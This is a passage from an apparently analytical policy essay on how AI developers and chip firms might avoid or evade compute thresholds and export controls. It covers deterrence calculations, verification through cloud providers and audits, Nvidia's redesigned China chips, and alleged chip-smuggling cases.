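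The remaining option is to place duties on the company. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models, since two models can differ by only a little fine-tuning. A company that already has the duties gains nothing by shifting compute from one model to another or calling a new model a modification of an old one. SB 53 partly works this way.

But a company-level rule needs its own threshold. If training one large model brings a company under the law, a newcomer still has a reason to keep the counted compute of its first model low, and the counting rules matter as much as before. If the threshold is annual revenue or spending, the counting rules matter much less, but the law may miss a small company with a dangerous model and cover a large one whose models are harmless. Companies near that threshold would also have a reason to split. Company-level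 duties are therefore most useful for established laboratories, which could hardly pass for small firms. To cover newcomers, the law would still need to count training compute broadly and let a regulator designate individual models.

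## Misreporting training compute

A developer that cannot get below a compute threshold by training less, or by lawfully counting less of its training, could evade the threshold by lying about the total or training a large model in secret. Whether evasion is worthwhile depends on who else knows the true figure and what the developer loses if the authorities find out. Few outsiders know a model's total today, and American fines are small, so the expected fine looks low. But a large AI company risks more than a fine, and it can often get the same result lawfully by disputing which compute counts toward the threshold.

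### Who knows the total

Developers plan their training runs and log the chips they use, so they know their total compute better than anyone else. European law relies on that knowledge by requiring them to notify the Commission themselves. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that they must also estimate their compute to within 30% and keep records of how they did so.

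Firms can estimate training compute from the model's design, using the formula 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. They can also estimate it from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Alexander Erben and colleagues discuss checking one estimate against the other in a 2025 study for the European Commission. The study shares the title *Training Compute Thresholds* with Heim and Koessler's paper.

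Suppose a developer declares 83 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, which implies just under 10²⁵ FLOPs. Its records show that it used 10,000 chips on the model for 100 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieved 40% of that, the chips performed about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Failed runs might explain the difference, but the regulator would have a reason to ask about it. Because both sets of records come from the developer, this comparison is more likely to catch a careless false report than a careful one.

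Honest errors also make deliberate misreporting harder to prove. With a 30% margin of error, a developer could in good faith estimate 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for a model that used 1.1 × 10²⁵. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, argues that training compute can be verified after training, but notes that there was no agreed standard for measuring it.

In California and New York, a developer may never have to report its training compute. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law's text, lists what a transparency report must contain, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The list does not include training compute, and the law does not require it in any other document. Evasion in these states would mostly mean crossing the threshold without disclosing it. New York could still require the figure, because the office that will administer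 the RAISE Act can demand additional information from large developers.

Most developers keep their training compute totals secret, so a false report could easily go unnoticed. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that developers report honestly.

### A comparison with wages and self-employment income

In the Danish audits, people hid a far larger share of the income that only they reported than of the income that third parties reported. Training compute is currently more like self-reported income, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires anyone outside the company to report how much compute it used. However, several outsiders do hold relevant information.

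| Source | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Many large developers have their own data centres |
| Chip purchases | The most computing a company could have done | Do not show what the chips did, and omit smuggled chips |
| Electricity use | How busy a data centre was | Serving customers also uses electricity |
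| Employees | The size and purpose of a run | May stay silent out of loyalty, fear or financial interest |
| Outside estimates | A rough total for a released model | Can be wrong by several times |

Chip purchases reveal much more about small companies than about large ones. At the speed in the example, 1,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and almost eight years to perform 10²⁶, so a startup with 1,000 chips is very unlikely to have secretly crossed the American threshold. A company with 100,000 chips could cross the European threshold in three days and the American one in a month, and use most of its chips for other things the rest of the year.

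Startups also tend to rent their chips, so cloud providers know more about them. This is useful because companies that have never crossed a threshold have the most to gain from appearing to stay below it. Established laboratories are harder to check from outside, but they have less to gain from hiding one more model.

### The chance of detection that would deter evasion

The evasion gamble is simpler at a notch, because the saving is a lump sum. Let *B* be the cost of the duties above the threshold, *F* the fine, and *p* the probability that the authority discovers the evasion and proves it. An honest developer pays *B*. A developer who evades pays nothing if it succeeds and *B* + *F* if it fails, so its average cost is *p*(*B* + *F*). Evasion stops paying when *p* reaches

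*B* / (*B* + *F*).

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to both deliberate and negligent breaches, including incorrect answers to a formal request for information. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

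The table shows the chance of detection at which evasion would stop saving a firm money. The costs of the duties are assumptions, in millions of euros or dollars, and the calculation also assumes that the authority always imposes the maximum fine.

| Law and maximum fine | Duties cost 1 million | Duties cost 5 million | Duties cost 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover up to €500 million: €15 million | 6% | 25% | 57% |
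| EU, turnover of €10 billion: €300 million | 0.3% | 1.6% | 6% |
| California, one violation: $1 million | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| New York, one later violation: $3 million | 25% | 63% | 87% |

If the duties cost 5 million, even a small risk of detection should deter a large company in Europe, but California would have to catch five out of six evaders to deter evasion. The formula may overstate the deterrent effect of the American laws, because it assumes that a developer who is caught pays the full cost of the duties as well as the fine, as a tax evader pays back taxes. But a state cannot collect the cost of reports and assessments that a developer skipped. A developer who saved $5 million and then paid a $1 million fine would still be $4 million better off, even if detection were certain.

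Each missing document might count as a separate violation, and ten violations in California would lower the 83% to 33%. The European figures are probably too low, because the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the 1.6% for the large company would rise to 14%.

The American fines for failing to publish documents or report incidents apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. A smaller developer above the compute threshold has light duties. It must still publish a transparency report, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't.

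### How likely detection is

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, so its enforcement record is short. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

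That team is small, but it has so few companies to watch that its 36 people could question every leading AI developer, whereas tax officials can audit only a small share of returns. Finding an undeclared model is harder, because there is no declaration to question. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped to write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report).

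Employees could report false compute totals that official checks miss. Suppose 50 people know that a total is false, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With five people, it is about 5%. The true figures may be lower, because colleagues have common loyalties and often own stock in the company. Even so, training a large model takes many people, so a false total is harder to keep secret than a self-employed plumber's cash payments.

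The Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report violations to California's attorney general, but this protects only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training may know how much compute it used without having that responsibility, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

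### Costs beyond the fine

In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Losing access to the European market could cost a developer much more than a fine. The duties cost the smaller company in the table €5 million. If detection also cost it €100 million in lost business, evasion would stop paying at a 4% chance of detection instead of 25%.

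If a company were caught lying about compute, customers, investors and governments would also have a reason to doubt its other statements about safety. This loss of trust matters most to companies that sell to cautious customers such as banks and hospitals, and less to a developer that releases its models for free or expects to go bankrupt in a year unless its next model succeeds.

Developers have even less reason to misreport training compute when they can lawfully defend a figure below the threshold. The ambiguities that Casper and colleagues describe can allow this, because the same model can be above or below a threshold depending on the counting rule. Clearer and broader counting rules would remove that defence, but they would also make lying more tempting unless the regulator could check the total.

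### Reports from cloud providers and auditors

If cloud providers had to report large training runs, the authority could check developers' compute figures against them, roughly as tax authorities check declared wages against employers' reports. Providers already measure their customers' use to bill them, and Erben and colleagues note that they could potentially verify this use without seeing a developer's proprietary information. The authority would need to combine reports from different providers, since a customer can rent from several. It would also need another source of information on developers that own their chips.

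A provider's report might not be fully independent either. Pakistani employers and workers could agree to change a reported wage, and a cloud company might similarly agree to change the compute it reports for an important customer, especially one it has invested in. But the provider would then risk penalties and damage to its own reputation to reduce the customer's duties.

Company auditors are another possible source. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the auditor's task as "to monitor model safety", with no mention of training compute. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).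 An auditor could help verify training compute if its contract gave it access to the chip records, but the company would still choose and pay the auditor.

California could also choose a definition of a frontier model that is easier to check. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models are covered. Revenue would be easier to verify than training compute because accountants already audit it, but it is a much worse indicator of what a model can do.

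### Logging every GPU-hour

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose much more detailed records. They want companies to be able to slow AI development by spending less of their compute on making models more capable, and to prove that they have done so. The unit is the GPU-hour, an hour of work by one AI chip. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips perform, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, it also records the code and data.
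2. It converts the hours of different chips into a common unit, then sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it placed outside capabilities research.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The same logs could help enforce a compute threshold, because an auditor could add up all the jobs behind one model. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the totals as part of their SB 53 safety frameworks. This would probably make a false total illegal in California, since the law bans large developers from making materially false statements about how they carry out their frameworks. The fine would be at most $1 million per violation. Dean and Larsen want to move the totals into financial disclosures or another channel with real liability as soon as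 possible.

They consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. Two of their main worries are that a company could do computing outside the logged systems or classify capabilities research as something else, neither of which requires an outright lie. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure.

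An error of 6% could still hide a large model. A company with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in a year. An error of 6% of that total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, more than seven times the European threshold. The scheme would therefore be better for verifying how a company divides its computing than for proving that it has not trained a particular model.

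### Why an international cap would be harder to enforce

The European and American laws let developers train models of any size if they accept the duties. A cap would be a far heavier burden because it would forbid training above the threshold. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a related measure, a mandatory temporary pause in the United States on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their compute for running models instead of developing them. Some proposals for an international agreement would set a limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs, a tenth of the European threshold.

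Suppose breaking a cap would be worth €2 billion to a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A fine of 3% of turnover would deter it only if the chance of detection were at least 87%, compared with 1.6% when the company was avoiding duties that cost €5 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be €18 billion, almost twice the company's annual turnover. A cap would therefore need much better detection than a reporting duty, or penalties other than fines, such as confiscating chips or prosecuting executives.

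Governments might also protect the companies that break it. A state that wants a powerful model for its armed forces, or suspects its rivals of cheating, could refuse to punish a violation even after other countries discovered it. It could also keep inspectors out of data centres and threaten employees who talk. Other countries would then have to rely on outside evidence, such as chip sales and satellite images of data centres, and chip smuggling makes sales records less reliable.

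A low cap makes misreporting harder to detect. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, 1,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days, so inspectors would have to track many fairly small groups of chips. A higher cap would leave them fewer sites to watch but permit more capable models, especially as training methods improve.

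## Chips redesigned to fall under export limits

The United States has limited exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The limits are thresholds on computing speed, similar to compute thresholds for AI models, but companies have had four years to respond to them. Chinese firms bought early. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, made slower versions for China. Other responses were renting restricted chips in third countries and smuggling chips into China.

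### Two versions of the threshold

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 for processing performance, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep sharing results.

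In October 2023 the government dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The upper tier of the new rule covered chips with a processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more, according to Mondaq. The lower tier covered chips with a processing performance from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a processing performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2, according to Export Compliance Daily. Exporters of certain lower-tier chips had to notify the government, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

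The density test prevents a designer from avoiding the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones that each score below 4,800 and linking them together. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* gives this as the test's purpose. A 200-square-millimetre chip that scored 4,000 would have a density of 20, far over the limit. A chip that scores below 1,600 still falls outside both tiers whatever its density, but a buyer would need about ten of them to match one H100, the A100's faster successor.

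### Buying before the deadline

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay before the 2022 limits would have let Chinese buyers acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. There was no such delay, so this prediction was never tested.

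Later purchases are better evidence. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024, partly because they feared new limits. The limits came in October, but unlike the rush to sell shares in December 1986, the orders came before anyone had announced a date for the change. Demand for AI chips was also growing everywhere after the success of ChatGPT, so these companies would probably have bought many of the chips anyway.

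### The A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia confirmed in November 2022, a month after the first rule, that it was selling a new chip in China, the A800, which was an A100 with a slower interconnect. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in March 2023. The 2023 rule covered both, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which went on sale in 2024.

| Chip | Processing performance | Interconnect, gigabytes a second | Performance density | Below the 2022 threshold? | Below both 2023 tiers? |
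|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | No | No |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia slowed the interconnect while the export rule included a test of interconnect speed. Once the government dropped that test, Nvidia restored the interconnect to full speed and cut processing performance instead. The H20 scores 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. The RTX 4090D, a gaming chip also redesigned for China, scores about 2% below the 4,800 limit that applied to it. As with the South African companies that followed their tax limit when it changed, Nvidia's shift from one threshold to the next is strong evidence that it responded deliberately.

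The government changed the threshold again in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect speed, the features Nvidia had kept or improved. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. The government agreed to license the chip a few months later.

### Products designed around a line

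Manufacturers were redesigning products to avoid taxes long before AI chips existed. American arrow makers avoided a tax on shafts of 18 inches or more by making them 17.9 inches long. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats soon appeared. *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) gives both examples and calls the practice tax-driven product innovation. The term covers new combinations of features that manufacturers could already make but had no reason to until the tax.

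Their model treats a product as a bundle of two characteristics. The law taxes the whole product at a higher rate when one of them exceeds a threshold. In an invented example, chips have units of memory and units of processing, each costing $1 before tax. Chips with up to 4 units of processing are untaxed, and others carry a 50% tax. A buyer with $12 can get 12 units in an untaxed chip, such as 8 of memory and 4 of processing, or 8 units in a taxed one, such as 2 of memory and 6 of processing.

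Buyers then fall into three groups. Those who wanted little processing are unaffected. Those who wanted somewhat more than 4 units settle for exactly 4 and take extra memory. Those who value processing most stay above 4 units and pay the tax. An export ban works like an infinitely high tax, so the last group has no lawful way to import what they want and has the strongest reason to rent chips abroad or smuggle them.

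In a 2009 paper, Kleven and Slemrod showed that the more similar two products are, the smaller the difference between their tax rates should be. Buyers can easily switch between similar products, so a large difference in tax changes many purchases for little benefit. The 2022 rule did the opposite by restricting the A100 but not the A800, although the two chips did arithmetic at the same speed. The notification tier of 2023 was a step towards a more gradual system. However, Kleven and Slemrod's result concerns the efficiency of taxes, and a government worried about military uses may accept a sharper line.

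### How real was the redesign?

The American Gas Guzzler Tax shows how small a real response to a threshold can be. Slemrod explains that the tax rises in steps as a car's fuel economy falls, for example from 22.5 to 22.4 miles per gallon. A step can add up to $1,300 in tax per car and adds about $800 on average. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Slemrod found that car makers adjusted their models' ratings to land just on the lower-tax side of a step. A slightly lighter part or a different tyre can be enough. Such a change does save fuel, unless the improvement appears only in the test, as it often did in Europe, but the saving is tiny compared with the change in tax.

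The A800 and H800 were also real responses, because their interconnects were physically slower. But they could do arithmetic as fast as the chips they replaced, and developers could partly compensate for the slower connections by writing software that sent less data between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule in 2023 because chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI", according to a quotation in Export Compliance Daily.

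The H20 was a much larger change for anyone training a model. It has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, so a buyer needs almost seven to do the same arithmetic as one H100. But the H20 has more memory than the original H100 (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and reads it about a fifth faster. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can produce answers from a finished model, so the H20 can match or beat the H100 at running models. Like the middle group of buyers in the theory, Chinese customers gave up processing performance, which the law measured, and got more and faster memory, which it didn't measure.

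Each of these redesigns changed more than the label. The clearest case of relabelling alone is in Houston, where prosecutors allege that a warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from restricted equipment and attached the name of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. The equipment was unchanged, and the false label was part of an alleged crime.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without importing chips by renting computing from a data centre in a country where the chips are legal. This resembles crossing a state border to buy alcohol where the tax is lower. Where rental is lawful, it is avoidance, because the company trains the same model on the same kind of chip in a different place.

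The government designed part of the 2023 rule to stop companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023). The rule required a licence to export restricted chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. Chinese companies could still rent from data centres owned by others, and the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on the risks of cloud providers in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*.

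The government moved to close this route on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts providing such computing later also needs a licence.

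Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the export threshold at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would perform just under 10²⁵ operations in a year. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the export threshold and still rent enough computing to train a model near the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but the training would take a year.

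Firms may also find ways to avoid the new threshold. The rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that select content on shopping sites and social media, so how a customer describes its work can affect whether the rule applies. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of past rentals "contestable", so it is unclear how much of this business was avoidance and how much was evasion.

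Ownership can also make it harder to tell avoidance from evasion. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Buying chips inside the United States is not an export, but sending them abroad afterwards may require a licence.

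### Smuggling

By December 2026 American prosecutors had brought at least five cases over Nvidia equipment, with 14 defendants. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes an alleged scheme in Tampa in which the supposed buyer was a property company that had never completed a property deal. In the alleged Los Angeles scheme, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need licences at the time. The November 2026 rule now requires licences for exports to both countries, and to Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent or headquarters.

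The most elaborate allegations involve servers made by Super Micro Computer. In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a site, but prosecutors allege that the team had seen dummies and that the real servers had gone to China. According to the indictment, a recording from that December shows a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

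In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips, and allege that 74 of the servers reached China. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). On 1 October, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a Californian technology company.

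*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the sums alleged in four of the American cases. The total probably leaves out the Super Micro case, which has three defendants (Liaw, Sun and a former manager), because Faisal's four cases have 11 defendants and the five in EconoTimes have 14. The total also excludes smugglers who haven't been caught.

### Were legal responses first, and were they larger?

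The legal responses seem to have come first. Nvidia had the A800 on sale within about a month of the first rule, and reporters described an underground market for restricted chips in Shenzhen in June 2023. But smuggling may have begun well before anyone noticed it. Prosecutions don't show when it started, because investigators may take years to bring charges.

How sales of redesigned chips compare with smuggling depends on the unit. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in mid-2024 that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China that year, for about $12 billion. The forecast is plausible, since Nvidia reported $17.1 billion in revenue from all its products in China in the year to January 2025. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median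 estimate of 140,000.

The H20s outnumber the smuggled chips about seven to one at the median estimate. But smugglers had little reason to carry chips that were legal to import, and an H100 does far more arithmetic than an H20. The table assumes that every smuggled chip was as fast as an H100 and uses 300,000 for "several hundred thousand".

| Chips reaching China in 2024 | Number | Total processing performance | Compared with the H20s |
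|---|---|---|---|
| H20s sold legally | 1,000,000 | 2.4 billion | – |
| Smuggled, low estimate | 10,000 | 0.16 billion | 7% |
| Smuggled, median estimate | 140,000 | 2.2 billion | 94% |
| Smuggled, high estimate | 300,000 | 4.7 billion | 200% |

Smuggling may therefore have supplied nearly as much processing performance as the H20 did, or more. The median is probably a little too high here, because some smuggled chips were older and slower than the H100. The comparison also leaves out rental, for which there is no good total, and any A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought before the 2023 rule. Counting these would raise the total for the legal responses. The ranking fits the number of chips well, but the evidence on computing power is too uncertain to confirm it.

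Costs help to explain why redesigned chips outnumber smuggled ones. Nvidia pays to design a chip once and can then sell a million of them, whereas smugglers need new buyers, papers and hiding places as they grow. Legal chips also come with a warranty and technical support. Smuggling is worth its higher cost mainly for fast chips that no legal import can replace.

Sales since 2024 are harder to interpret because both governments have changed what is allowed. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because the Chinese government, which wants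 companies to rely less on American technology, had restricted imports. A fall in legal sales may now reflect Chinese policy more than the American threshold.

### Sellers, buyers and model developers

Buyers and sellers in the chip trade have different options, whereas in the cost model one firm compares every response and chooses the cheapest. Nvidia can redesign a chip but would risk its whole business by organising smuggling. A Chinese laboratory cannot redesign Nvidia's chips, but it can use slower ones, rent chips or buy smuggled ones, and American courts may be unable to punish it for smuggled purchases. The mix of responses therefore depends on who has which options as well as on what each option costs.

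A model developer has both roles, so it can weigh a smaller training run against counting less of its compute or filing a false report. Unlike the Chinese laboratory, it can also cross the threshold lawfully by accepting the duties that follow. Chip smugglers have no such lawful option, so the number of smugglers is a poor guide to how many developers would lie to avoid a reporting duty.
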